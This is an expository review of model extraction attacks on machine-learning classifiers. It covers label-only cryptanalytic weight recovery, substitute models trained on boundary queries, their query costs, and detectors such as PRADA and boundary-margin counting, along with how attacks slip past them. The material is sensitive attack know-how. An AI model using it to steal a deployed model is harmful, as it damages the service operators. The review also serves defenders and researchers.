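In deeper layers, a neuron's critical surface is not flat in the input space, because the earlier layers bend it. But an attacker who has recovered the first layer can compute that layer's outputs at every dual point. In the space of those outputs, a second-layer neuron's surface is flat again, so the same geometry applies. However, ReLU sets many of the outputs to zero, and a dual point gives no information about the weights attached to neurons that are off there, so the attacker needs several dual points with different neurons on. The attack then continues layer by layer, and any mistake in one layer carries over to the next.

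Some neurons may have no effect on the shape of the boundary at all. This method cannot find their weights.

### From exact scores to labels

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assumed that the attacker sees the exact logits. Their five target networks had between 210 and 100,480 parameters and between 20 and 128 hidden neurons. Their attack computed signatures efficiently but needed an exhaustive search to find the signs. Other researchers later removed the need for that search, and by 2026 there was a complete attack on trained networks, which still used exact scores.

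The attacks that recover weights from exact scores did not work with labels alone. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, point out that the researchers who developed several of the main exact-score attacks had described label-only access as a defence. They present the first weight-recovery attack that uses only labels. It applies to classifiers with two classes and a single output score, where the attacker learns from each answer only whether the score is positive.

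Its cost rises very steeply. For a network with d inputs, n hidden neurons and k hidden layers, the number of queries grows in proportion to

d · 2ⁿ · log₂(1/ε)

where ε is the precision that the attacker wants. The computation grows in proportion to n · 2^(n² + n + k). For four neurons in two layers, that expression is about 17 million. For ten neurons in two layers, it is about 5 × 10³⁴ or, in words, hopeless. According to Carlini and colleagues, the largest networks that this attack extracted had four hidden neurons. Some of the targets nevertheless had around 100,000 parameters, which is possible with so few neurons only if nearly all the parameters are weights on a very large number of inputs. Those extractions took several hours on one processor core.

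Carlini and colleagues describe the number of queries in this earlier attack as polynomial. This seems inconsistent with the formula, in which each additional neuron doubles the number of queries.

Their own attack was meant to need only a polynomial number of queries and polynomial computation time. They tried it on a network with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They recovered most neurons' weights to at least 18 bits of precision, an error of roughly one part in 260,000. They also recovered all 832 signs correctly, although 13 neurons needed a second run to reach enough confidence. The early layers required a few thousand dual points and the later ones up to millions, partly because some neurons were almost always off. Computing the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and they estimate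 about 8.5 hours for the signs.

But this experiment used more than labels. The program calculated the direction of each flat piece from the network's weights, which saved the thousands of searches per bend. It also skipped the grouping step, which Carlini and colleagues say would have taken weeks if done naively. For every layer, it assumed that the earlier layers were perfect. The sign step started from dual points and boundary directions supplied in advance. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* notes that this step also detected switching neurons by reading their internal states. Carlini and colleagues do not give the total number of queries a real attacker would need.

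An updated version of the paper adds a complete label-only run. This run has a different limitation, because its target was an artificial network built for the purpose. The network's weights did not come from training, and its structure made the signs easier to find.

The CIFAR-10 experiment is good evidence that the boundary's shape contains the information needed to reconstruct the weights. But an outsider would have had to replace all of those shortcuts with queries, so the experiment is weak evidence that one could have extracted that network.

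### Is the attack really polynomial?

The attack needs at least two dual points for each neuron, and it can find them only if the neuron sometimes switches between on and off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that some neurons in deep networks almost never switch. If a neuron turns off for only one input in a billion, an attacker who samples a million random inputs is unlikely to find one that turns it off.

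An attacker can ignore neurons that are always off, because they contribute nothing to the output. Neurons that are always on do contribute, but an attacker who cannot find their weights has to leave them out.

To see how common this is, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, reaching average accuracies of 94.7% and 84.8%. They fed the networks random inputs from a normal distribution and recorded how often each neuron was on. The probability of seeing one of a layer's most extreme neurons switch fell exponentially with depth. They also collected a million dual points and found that a neuron's share of them was roughly proportional to how often it switched. If that pattern holds generally, the number of queries needed to find every neuron grows exponentially with depth.

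Missing even one always-on neuron limits how accurately an attacker can recover the next layer. In another test, Ito and colleagues assumed that the attacker had missed one such neuron in the ninth layer and then tried to recover neurons in the tenth. Using more dual points reduced the error at first, but the improvement levelled off before the error reached zero. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, although an attacker cannot choose the target's width.

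The paper then proposes a workaround called cross-layer extraction. The ReLU never changes the output of an always-on neuron, so the neuron just passes a weighted sum of its inputs to the next layer. The attacker can recover that sum from the bends that next-layer neurons cause. If several neurons in a layer are always on, the attacker gets only mixtures of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the layer's effect. In tests on MNIST networks with 1, 2 and 13 always-on neurons in the fourth layer, the recovered mixtures matched the true weights almost perfectly.

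If the copy treats neurons that are almost always on or almost always off as fixed, it may disagree with the target when one of them switches. If there are 20 such neurons, and each departs from its usual state with a probability of at most one in a million, the copy matches the target with a probability of at least 99.998% on inputs from the distribution used to measure those probabilities.

So the answer to the question in their title depends on what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues' polynomial claim assumes that every neuron switches often enough to be found, and that assumption fails for the 20-layer networks, at least when inputs are sampled this way. The objection matters most if success requires functional equivalence. It should do little to reassure an operator, because almost any attacker would be satisfied with a copy that disagrees with the target on only a few inputs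 in 100,000.

Numerical error may be the more serious obstacle. Ito and colleagues call both attacks "entirely theoretical" because both depend on the attacker locating dual points without noise. Their experiments therefore test the mathematics and do not demonstrate a label-only attack on a service.

### Faster grouping

Grouping and sign recovery, two steps that Carlini and colleagues had skipped or simplified, became much more efficient in 2026. For grouping, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the comparison of whole faces with less demanding tests.

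One of these tests uses only the directions of the flat pieces on either side of each bend. In the invented network, the piece y = 2 has coefficients (0, 1) and the piece 2x + y = 2 has coefficients (2, 1). Their difference, (2, 0), is a multiple of h₁'s weights, (1, 0). If two bends belong to the same neuron, the span of each pair of directions contains that neuron's weight vector, so the four directions span at most three dimensions instead of four, which a computer can check quickly. The other test calculates an approximate weight vector from each dual point and looks for vectors that are nearly parallel. It grouped 2,000 dual points in about a minute, while Chen, Tang and colleagues estimate that the original method would have taken 847 hours.

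With grouping out of the way, they could run signature recovery on small networks through labels alone:

| Target | Recovered | Queries | Hours | Largest weight error | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network with 64 inputs, layer 1 | 64 of 64 neurons | 21 million | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Labels only |
| Same network, layer 2 | 64 of 64 neurons | 1.8 billion | 4.2 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | Labels only |
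| Same network, layer 3 | 26 of 64 neurons | 4.9 billion | 6.6 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | Labels only |
| LeNet-5, both convolutional layers | All kernels | 2.1 billion | 12.7 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | Labels only |
| Network with 3,072 inputs, layer 1 | 256 of 256 neurons | 7.2 million | 6.4 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | Labels, plus gradients from inside the network |
| Same network, layer 2 | 238 of 256 neurons | 7.2 million | 4.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Labels, plus gradients from inside the network |

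On the fully connected networks, these runs recovered signatures and left the signs open, so they did not produce working copies.

The low query counts in the last two rows could easily mislead an operator. The network with 3,072 inputs has the same layout as the one that Carlini and colleagues attacked, but its count is low because the program read the boundary's directions from inside the network. The 64-input network gives a better idea of how many queries an attack needs without that access. Its second layer took 1.8 billion queries for about 300,000 dual points, or roughly 6,000 per dual point. That is about 48 queries for each of the 126 searches needed to measure the two directions. At the same rate per search, the larger network would need about 295,000 queries per dual point. As a rough estimate, the 100,000 dual points in the 3,072-input experiment would then have required about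 30 billion queries, around 4,000 times the figure in the table.

### Convolutional networks and the price of withholding scores

LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network. Such networks slide the same small set of weights, called a kernel, across the whole picture, so many neurons share their weights. Chen, Tang and colleagues therefore group together dual points from different neurons that share a kernel. The attacker then needs fewer dual points, because a point from any of those neurons can be used.

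An earlier attack on LeNet-5 used raw output scores and needed about 160 million queries to recover the same two layers. The label-only attack needed about 13 times as many. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the methods differ in other ways and the label-only attack reached a higher precision. Still, it suggests that withholding scores increases the number of queries this kind of extraction needs but doesn't prevent it.

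Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) claim a complete label-only attack on convolutional networks in polynomial time.

### Signs without extra queries, and a complete copy

Walking along the boundary to find a sign is difficult with labels alone. The attacker has to tell real bends from measurement errors and choose steps small enough not to skip a bend but large enough to save queries. They must also measure the boundary's direction again after each unwanted bend, and repeat the whole process at hundreds of dual points per neuron.

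*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, which Ito, Miura and Todo published in September 2026, avoids the walk. Where a neuron is on, the boundary's direction contains an extra multiple of that neuron's weights. That direction should therefore tend to line up more strongly with the weights, pointing either the same way or the opposite way, than the boundary's direction where the neuron is off.

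The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how well they line up. It is 0 at a right angle and 1 or −1 when they are parallel. At the corner (0, 2) of the hexagon, the cosine with h₁'s weights is 0 on the left and 0.89 on the right, which correctly suggests that h₁ is active on the right. At (0, −2), the cosine has the same magnitude on both sides, 0.71, so it doesn't indicate the side on which h₁ is active. The method therefore combines many dual points. It also corrects for the distortion that earlier layers introduce and for the tendency of trained neurons to point in similar directions.

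The attacker already has these dual points from the signature step, so finding the signs usually takes no extra queries. In a test of sign recovery on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, 50 dual points per neuron were enough to get 506 of 510 signs right in layers 2 to 5.

Ito, Miura and Todo then combined all the steps and ran them using only labels. Their targets were networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Every copy agreed with its target on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. They describe this as, to their knowledge, the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks.

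Even at this size, the basic method needed corrections. Bends from different neurons sometimes passed the grouping test and produced neurons that did not exist, and some signatures were missing weights. The attack had to check candidate neurons against the boundary, search for more dual points and use cross-layer extraction to fill in the missing weights.

The 100,000 random inputs came from a normal distribution, so the 98% doesn't directly measure how well the copies classify real pictures.

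### How far the tested networks are from deployed ones

In these experiments, the only trained deep networks copied completely from labels alone had 64 or 96 hidden neurons. The CIFAR-10 network was much larger, but it classified only 52% of test pictures correctly. Carlini and colleagues mention a Google model with a far more sophisticated architecture that reaches 99.5% on the same task. Apart from the convolutional work, the attacks described here apply to fully connected ReLU networks, and deployed image and language models usually contain other components.

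These attacks also assume that the attacker knows how many layers the target has and how many neurons are in each, though this may change. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) tries to remove this assumption, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks. The target may also have a standard architecture that an attacker can guess, or identify from response times as Shukla and colleagues did.

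The assumption about inputs is harder for an attacker to get around. The published attacks send arbitrary real numbers, and the target computes its answers at high precision. A service that accepts image files typically receives each colour value as a whole number between 0 and 255, so a bisection along one feature must stop after about eight halvings, compared with about 48 in the 64-input experiment. Some services for tabular data accept decimal numbers with many digits, which is much closer to the published setting. An operator can easily check how many distinct values the interface accepts for each feature and whether it rounds them before they reach the model.

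The number of queries is also an obstacle. At 100 queries per second, the 1.8 billion needed for one layer of 64 neurons would take about 210 days. For most services, exact recovery of a large network from labels is currently an unlikely threat, and an attacker would do better to train an approximate copy. The risk is greatest for operators who run a small fully connected network, accept precise numerical inputs and set no firm limit on queries. They can't rely on withholding confidence scores to protect the weights.

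## Training a copy on queries near the boundary

An attacker who can't make billions of queries can train a new model to imitate the target's answers instead of trying to recover its weights. The attacker can then use this copy to choose the next queries. Finding the copy's decision boundary takes no queries to the target, because the attacker owns the copy. As the copy improves, its boundary moves closer to the target's.

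### The training loop

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, describe a general procedure that covers most attacks of this kind:

1. Collect some seed inputs and query the target for their labels.
2. Choose an architecture and training settings, and train a first copy.
3. Generate new inputs, usually near the copy's own boundary.
4. Query the target on these inputs and add the answers to the training data.
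5. Retrain the copy, then return to step 3 until the query budget runs out.

In the loan example, the true cut-off is an income of 20 plus twice the debt. Suppose the first copy puts it at 30 plus twice the debt. For a debt of 10, the copy's cut-off is 50 and the true one is 40. The attacker queries the target with a debt of 10 and an income of 49. The copy would refuse this loan, but the target approves it. Retraining on this answer moves the copy's cut-off down, so the next round of queries will be closer to 40.

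The target's confidence score at 49 is 0.71, so the operator might not count this as a boundary query. An attacker who picks queries near the copy's boundary will land near the target's boundary only once the copy is fairly good. A detector that measures closeness to the target's boundary may therefore react only after the attacker has a usable copy.

### Three ways to choose the next inputs

One way is line search, which Tramèr and colleagues used against small neural networks. The attacker first queries random points, then looks between labelled points for places where the copy's label changes. This is bisection again, but the attacker does the halving on the copy and sends only the final point to the target, so the log contains no shrinking steps. In *SCME*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) skip the search and blend pairs of artificial images in random proportions to explore the space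 between classes.

Another way is to follow the copy's gradient, as Papernot and colleagues did in 2017. The gradient shows, for each feature, whether raising it makes the copy more or less sure of a label. The attacker shifts every feature by the same small amount in whichever direction makes the copy less sure:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ L(x, c))

Here c is the target's label for x, L is the copy's loss (which is large when the copy assigns c a low probability), and λ is the step size.

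Suppose the copy of the loan model is now accurate and the step size is 5. The first step changes an approved applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 into one with 55 and 15, whom the target also approves. The second step gives 50 and 20, which the target refuses. Because the label is now "refuse", the third step goes in the opposite direction and lands on 55 and 15 again, which wastes a query. Juuti and colleagues saw the same problem on a toy task with three classes, where new points soon overlapped with old ones. Their variant moves each point toward a randomly chosen other class and divides the move into smaller steps, so that features can change by different amounts.

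The original method doubles the training data in every round, so 100 seed images become 102,400 after ten rounds. In the query log, most images have a near-copy that differs by a fixed amount in almost every pixel. The PRADA detector, from the same paper, tests for this kind of artificial spacing between images.

The remaining approach leaves the inputs as they are. The attacker takes a large public collection and queries only the items about which the copy is most uncertain. This is active learning, which researchers developed to save on human labelling. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, use it against services that return only labels. After an initial random batch, each round of their attack narrows the collection in three steps:

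1. Keep the inputs for which the copy's scores have the highest entropy, meaning that they are spread most evenly over the classes.
2. Group these inputs by how that entropy responds to small changes in the input, and keep a varied selection.
3. Find the inputs, among those already queried, on which the copy fits the target's answers worst, and keep the new candidates that are closest to them.

The last step is indirect because the attacker can't know how the target will label a candidate without paying for the query.

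This selection produced more accurate copies than rival methods did with the same number of queries. Karmakar and Basu used 1,863 pictures of handwritten letters to copy a logistic regression that recognises digits with 90.8% accuracy. Their copy reached 74.0%, while the best of the rival selection methods, which included random choice, reached 52.6%. Against an image classifier that was 91.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, 8,429 pictures from the public collection ImageNet gave a copy with 56.1% accuracy, compared with about 41% for the best rival. That copy was still much less accurate than its target, and the selection could not make up for the difference between the public pictures and the target's own.

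These queries would be hard to recognise from the inputs alone. They are unaltered photographs with no near-duplicates, and the copy's uncertainty about them doesn't guarantee that the target is uncertain too. Their subject matter would be a more obvious sign, such as images of letters sent to a model that reads digits.

Attackers can also combine altered inputs with active learning, as CloudLeak does. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists CloudLeak among the attacks that explicitly probe the boundary.

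### What natural seed images contribute

Juuti and colleagues compared line search and gradient steps with their own variants on two target models. One classified handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, and the other classified 43 kinds of traffic sign with 95% accuracy. The line-search attack started from random pixels, while the others started from ten natural images per class. Each attack used 102,400 queries on digits and 110,880 on signs.

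| Target | Method | Agreement from seeds alone | Agreement after all queries | Evasion success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Line search from random inputs | | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Digits | Gradient steps | 40.0% | 95.1% | 10.6% |
| Digits | Targeted variant | 82.9% | 97.9% | 39.3% |
| Signs | Line search from random inputs | | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Signs | Gradient steps | 4.8% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Signs | Targeted variant | 32.0% | 47.6% | 84.8% |
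| Signs | Random colour changes | 32.0% | 62.5% | 27.5% |

The agreement figures come from test images and give each class equal weight, so rare signs count as much as common ones. For the evasion test, images were altered using the copy to get a particular wrong label. Evasion success is the share of these images that the target gave that same label.

On digits, line search did worse than guessing, which would give about 10%, even though it saw the target's full confidence scores and had the highest agreement on random inputs of the methods tested. The attack learned how the target classifies random noise, which is almost no help in predicting how it classifies digits. Tramèr and colleagues had succeeded with random inputs on much smaller networks, which had at most 2,225 parameters, compared with 486,011 in the digit network.

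Natural images raised agreement far more per query than artificial ones. With 50 natural images per class and no artificial queries, agreement reached 93% on digits (500 queries) and 47% on signs (2,150 queries). The original gradient method on digits and the targeted variant on signs achieved similar results with fewer natural images but over 100,000 queries. Juuti and colleagues concluded that natural seeds are necessary for high agreement on test images.

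Better-chosen queries help less than the table suggests, though. The original gradient attack and the targeted variant started from the same number of seeds, and the gap between 40.0% and 82.9% appeared before either had sent an artificial query. The gap came from the training settings, which Juuti and colleagues tuned by testing combinations on the labelled seeds. When they tuned both attacks on digits, the targeted steps improved agreement by less than one percentage point. An attacker can do this tuning in private, so it doesn't appear in the log.

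The random colour changes gave the best agreement on signs, even though they don't aim at a boundary. Juuti and colleagues suggest this is because the sign photographs differ greatly in contrast, so changing the colours made the attacker's few images more like the target's training data. On digits, where changing the colours only changes the brightness, the method did worse than gradient steps.

But the copy trained on colour changes was much less useful for fooling the target, with an evasion success of 27.5% compared with 84.8% for the targeted variant. So colour changes were the better queries for stealing a working sign reader, but steps towards the boundary were better for preparing to evade the target.

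### Boundary sampling without natural images

Later attacks managed without natural seeds by sending many more queries. Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024), in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, start from random noise and find the boundary by a process modelled on evolution. For two of their three targets, one round works as follows:

1. Query the target on 20,000 inputs and record the highest confidence score for each.
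2. Keep the 6,000 inputs for which this score is lowest.
3. Add a little random noise to these inputs to produce the next 20,000.

Over the rounds, an input that the target classifies confidently moves towards a tie between two classes, then along that boundary towards places where three or more classes tie. After 30 or 40 rounds, the attacker trains a copy on everything collected in those rounds. The attacker needs confidence scores to rank the inputs.

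The copies reached 86.3% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, where the target had 93.1%, and 74.6% on CIFAR-10, where the target had 82.5%. The attacks took 620,000 queries on Fashion-MNIST and 820,000 on CIFAR-10. The most accurate competing attack in the same tests used hundreds of millions of queries and scored slightly lower on both tasks.

To see whether the boundary itself mattered, Biton Dor and Mirsky reversed the selection rule so that the attack kept the inputs with the highest confidence, and gave both versions the same number of queries:

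| Target | Accuracy, low-confidence queries | Accuracy, high-confidence queries | Evasion success, low | Evasion success, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 73.9% | 87.6% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.6% | 73.7% | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| Ten monkey species | 73.5% | 68.3% | 68.7% | 48.2% |

The boundary queries did better on all three tasks, but their accuracy advantage on CIFAR-10 is about the size of the reported error, and high-confidence queries did better in the first few rounds. Both versions generated their queries from noise, so the result is evidence that boundary queries work better than high-confidence ones when the attacker has no realistic images. It doesn't show that they work better than natural images.

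This attack should be fairly easy to detect because it sends hundreds of thousands of noisy inputs, and the target's confidence in them falls from one round to the next. Biton Dor and Mirsky themselves note that low-confidence inputs are rare in typical use, so an operator might detect and block the attack.

### Boundary queries against natural data

More recent evidence is mixed. Shen and colleagues report that, for models that classify the nodes of a network, attackers must query near the boundary to get a better copy. Their defence depends on this claim, so independent confirmation would be useful. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe using data from the target's own domain as the most straightforward approach to extraction.

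*Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), is the broadest recent study of these choices. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers using only the labels returned, with 180 configurations per classifier and 1,000 to 45,000 queries. They chose inputs at random, by active learning, by gradient steps or by a combination of the last two. They list main findings about the target, the training and the attacker's data, but none that attributes an attack's success to how the queries were chosen. For example, attacks worked better when the attacker's images were more complex than the target's training data, and worse when they were simpler.

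They also found that copies reproduce a target's correct labels much more reliably than its mistakes. Improving a model's accuracy therefore makes it easier to copy with high agreement, and also more worth copying.

One of Oliynyk and colleagues' attacks used no real data. The attacker used a public image generator to make pictures resembling the target's subject matter, and the attack worked with fewer queries than the target had training images. They say it performed about as well as earlier data-free attacks that needed around a hundred times as many queries. This weakens the claim that natural seeds are necessary, since realistic images seem to be enough and anyone can now generate them.

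There is also a theoretical reason why boundary queries help in some cases and not in others. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, applies a result from active learning to extraction. If the attacker sees only labels and accepts an error rate of ε, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to

d · θ · log(1/ε)

where d measures how flexible the family of possible models is. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how slowly the region of doubtful inputs shrinks as labels come in, and it lies between 1 and 1/ε. In the model with a single threshold, an attacker who has narrowed the error to 1% of inputs needs to worry about only 2% of them, the 1% on either side of the estimate, so θ is about 2. Choosing queries near the boundary then saves a great deal.

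If a model approves everyone except applicants in one narrow band of incomes, the band could be anywhere until a query lands in it, so every input remains in doubt. θ is then close to 1/ε, and an attacker who chooses queries carefully does hardly better than one who picks them at random. A neural network's boundary can enclose small pockets like this, so boundary queries aren't guaranteed to work better than random ones against it.

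In Gaikwad's experiments on seven two-class tasks, attackers who received a counterfactual with each label needed up to 200 times fewer queries than a published label-only attack. This reduction comes from more informative answers, so it is not evidence that the attackers chose better queries.

Choosing uncertain items can also fail outside security. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that selection methods can do no better than random choice, or worse, when there are few labels to start with, when the batches are large, or when the available data differ from the data that matter. In one study it cites, Kholghi and colleagues (2018) compared seven methods for choosing which environmental recordings to label. Margin sampling, which picks the items whose top two classes are closest to a tie, was the only one that never beat random choice. An attacker with a handful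 of seeds and a public image collection may well face the same problem.

### When the target only supplies labels

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) raise the more basic objection that an attacker who already has some data similar to the target's training data uses the target mainly to label data and learns little about its boundaries.

Their simplest attacker queries a random part of the target's own training set and trains on the answers. On CIFAR-10, with a 95.5% accurate target, querying 10% of the training set produced a copy with 79.2% accuracy, and querying 50% produced one with 92.1%. They then compared three versions of this attacker: one trained on the target's full scores, one on its labels alone, and one on the correct labels without using the target at all. The copies had nearly the same accuracy in all three cases and learned at about the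 same speed.

Adding images from unrelated collections helped an attacker who had only 1% of the training set, but improved accuracy by at most 1.4% for one who had half of it. Shafran and colleagues also replaced the target's answers to unfamiliar inputs with consistent but made-up ones. In the image experiments, this removed most of the benefit of the extra queries, which suggests that they had helped only because the target happened to behave similarly on unfamiliar and familiar images.

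If the target only provides labels, stealing it makes sense only when its labels are cheaper than the alternatives. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images commercially would cost $2,000 to $2,400. To beat the higher price, an attacker who needs 20 million artificial queries would have to pay less than $0.00012 per query, while one who needs only 3,000 well-chosen images could pay up to $0.80 each. They conclude that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat, but make an exception for fields such as medicine, where labels are expensive.

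This objection is convincing for a thief who wants a working product, but it leaves the question open for an attacker who wants to study the target, because Shafran and colleagues measured accuracy and left high-fidelity extraction out of scope. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, even copies trained on the target's own training set often disagreed with the target on inputs altered to cross the boundary, so an attacker who wants to exploit the target's particular errors still has a reason to probe near the boundary.

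Some theft therefore can't be detected by looking for queries near the boundary. The attacker with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set sends 5,000 ordinary pictures, in any order and without needing to wait for answers between queries. Some of the pictures will fall near the boundary, but no more than in the traffic of an honest customer with similar pictures. Lowering a boundary detector's threshold would only flag more of those customers. To look for this kind of theft, an operator has to rely on the number of queries and the range of inputs they cover, but a customer sorting a large archive of pictures could look the same.

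## Recognising boundary probing in one account's queries

An operator has to look at an account's history, because one query near the boundary isn't enough to judge a customer. The operator can check how many queries fall near the boundary, how far apart they are, whether they include near-duplicates, how they compare with the inputs the service expects, and how much of the model the answers have revealed so far. Each check needs different data and misses some kinds of attack.

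### Counting queries near the boundary

The most direct signal is the number of queries that fall within a narrow margin around the decision boundary, the point where the model's answer changes. This method comes from digital watermarking, where a publisher hides a pattern in a picture and a detector checks for it. To remove the pattern without ruining the picture, an attacker sends the detector many slightly different versions close to its boundary, so some watermark detectors count the queries that fall there. *Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018; earlier version titled *Fraternal Twins*) applied the same count to decision trees.

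The method draws a margin along the edges of each leaf's region, with a width that depends on how the data there are spread. For each leaf, it computes the ratio of an account's queries inside the margin to those outside, then averages the ratios over all leaves. An average above 0.3 triggers an alarm.

Bisection quickly concentrates queries in such a margin. If the margin in the loan example runs from 38 to 42, around the cut-off of 40, the first three queries fall outside it and all later ones fall inside, so 17 of the first 20 queries are in the margin.

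Quiring and colleagues ran Tramèr and colleagues' tree attack on five small datasets and blocked the attacker at the first alarm. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Dataset | Leaves in the tree | Queries to copy the whole tree | Queries before the block | Leaves copied by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20% |
| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% |
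| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% |

The attacker never recovered more than a fifth of the leaves, but the alarm came later on larger trees, probably because the average covers all leaves and an attack works through them one at a time.

Juuti and colleagues object that the method doesn't extend to inputs with many features or to neural networks, because it assumes simple, straight boundaries between classes. They also say its false-alarm rate is unknown and might be high, since an honest customer can explore large parts of the input space.

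The point about false alarms is only partly right. Quiring and colleagues did simulate honest users, and none of them raised an alarm, although the test was easy. A customer who explores widely doesn't necessarily send many queries close to a decision boundary. The concern applies better to detectors that measure how much of the input space an account has covered, which Juuti and colleagues criticise in the same passage.

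The objection about high-dimensional inputs is stronger. Suppose a leaf has limits on both sides in every feature, and the margin takes up 5% of the range at each end. With two features, 81% of the leaf lies outside the margin. With 11 features it is 31%, and with 100 features less than 0.003%, so almost any random point in the leaf would count as a boundary query. Real inputs aren't spread evenly, and most leaves have limits in only a few features, but Quiring and colleagues tested at most 17 features.

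Measuring an input's distance to a neural network's decision boundary is difficult because the boundary curves, and finding its nearest point takes a search. The gap between the top two class scores is an easy substitute, but the same gap can correspond to a large distance for one input and a tiny one for another.

Low confidence on a single query is a weak signal of model stealing for neural networks. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* that it worked well only on a simple digit model. However, their attack queries were unaltered pictures from other datasets, so the test does not show whether counting low-confidence queries across a whole account would reveal boundary probing.

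HODA, by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, uses hardness instead of confidence. A query's hardness is how late in training the model settles on a label for it. HODA compares the distribution of hardness in an account's queries with the distribution in ordinary queries. To measure hardness, the operator has to keep versions of the model from different stages of training.

### Measuring the spacing between queries

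PRADA ignores the boundary and looks at how far apart an account's queries are. For each new query, it does the following:

1. Record the class that the target assigns to the query.
2. Measure the distance from the query to every input in the account's reference set for that class, and keep the smallest. The first query in a class starts the set.
3. Add this smallest distance to a list that covers all the account's classes.
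4. Add the query to the reference set if its smallest distance is above a cut-off. The cut-off is the mean of the distances recorded for that set, minus one standard deviation, and it never goes down.
5. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, leave out any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean.
6. Test whether the remaining distances follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and raise an alarm if they fit it too poorly.

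For images, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The reference set leaves out queries that are very close to earlier ones, which limits storage and the number of comparisons. In Juuti and colleagues' tests, the reference set for an honest client who sent 6,000 queries took up between 1 and 30 megabytes, depending on the size of the images.

The last step uses the Shapiro–Wilk test, whose statistic is

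W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍₁₎, x₍₂₎ and so on are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, x̄ is their mean, and the aᵢ are fixed weights based on the expected sorted values of a normal sample. W is close to 1 when the distances roughly follow a normal distribution and lower when they don't.

The reason to expect a normal distribution is that the distance between two random points in a bounded space is almost normally distributed. But PRADA records the smallest of many distances, which that result doesn't cover. The support for the method is therefore empirical. Juuti and colleagues measured the distances for ordinary digits and traffic signs and found that they were close to normal.

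An invented example shows why artificial queries look different. A digit picture has 784 pixels, with values that can run from 0 to 1. If the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1, the new picture is √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8 away from the old one, whichever digit it shows. The distance is a little smaller if some pixels are already at the limit of their range. Take ten smallest distances from an ordinary account:

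4.7, 5.5, 6.0, 6.4, 6.8, 7.2, 7.6, 8.0, 8.5, 9.3

These give W = 0.995. Now take an attacker who has sent some natural pictures and then five altered ones:

2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 5.5, 6.4, 7.2, 8.0, 9.3

The spike at 2.8 lowers W to 0.82. Later rounds can add more spikes, such as one at a distance of 5.6 if two steps go in the same direction and the reference set did not keep the picture in between.

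Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on the digit and traffic-sign attacks from their own study. The table gives the number of queries before the first alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of 50-query blocks from simulated honest clients that contained an alarm:

| Task and threshold for W | False alarms | Line search | Gradient steps | Targeted variant | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
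| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | |
| Signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, without photo sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from one kind of query to another. The gradient and colour attacks began with 100 natural images of digits or 430 of signs, and the line search began with 5,000 random inputs. PRADA reacts to the artificial queries that follow, so the attacker has already learned whatever the first phase revealed.

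On digits, the targeted variant's copy reached most of its final agreement with the target from the natural pictures alone, but its evasion success was only 6.5% at that stage, compared with 39.3% at the end. On signs, evasion success rose from 16.9% after the natural pictures to 84.8% at the end. Blocking an account early therefore does more to stop someone who is preparing to evade the target than someone who just wants a working digit reader.

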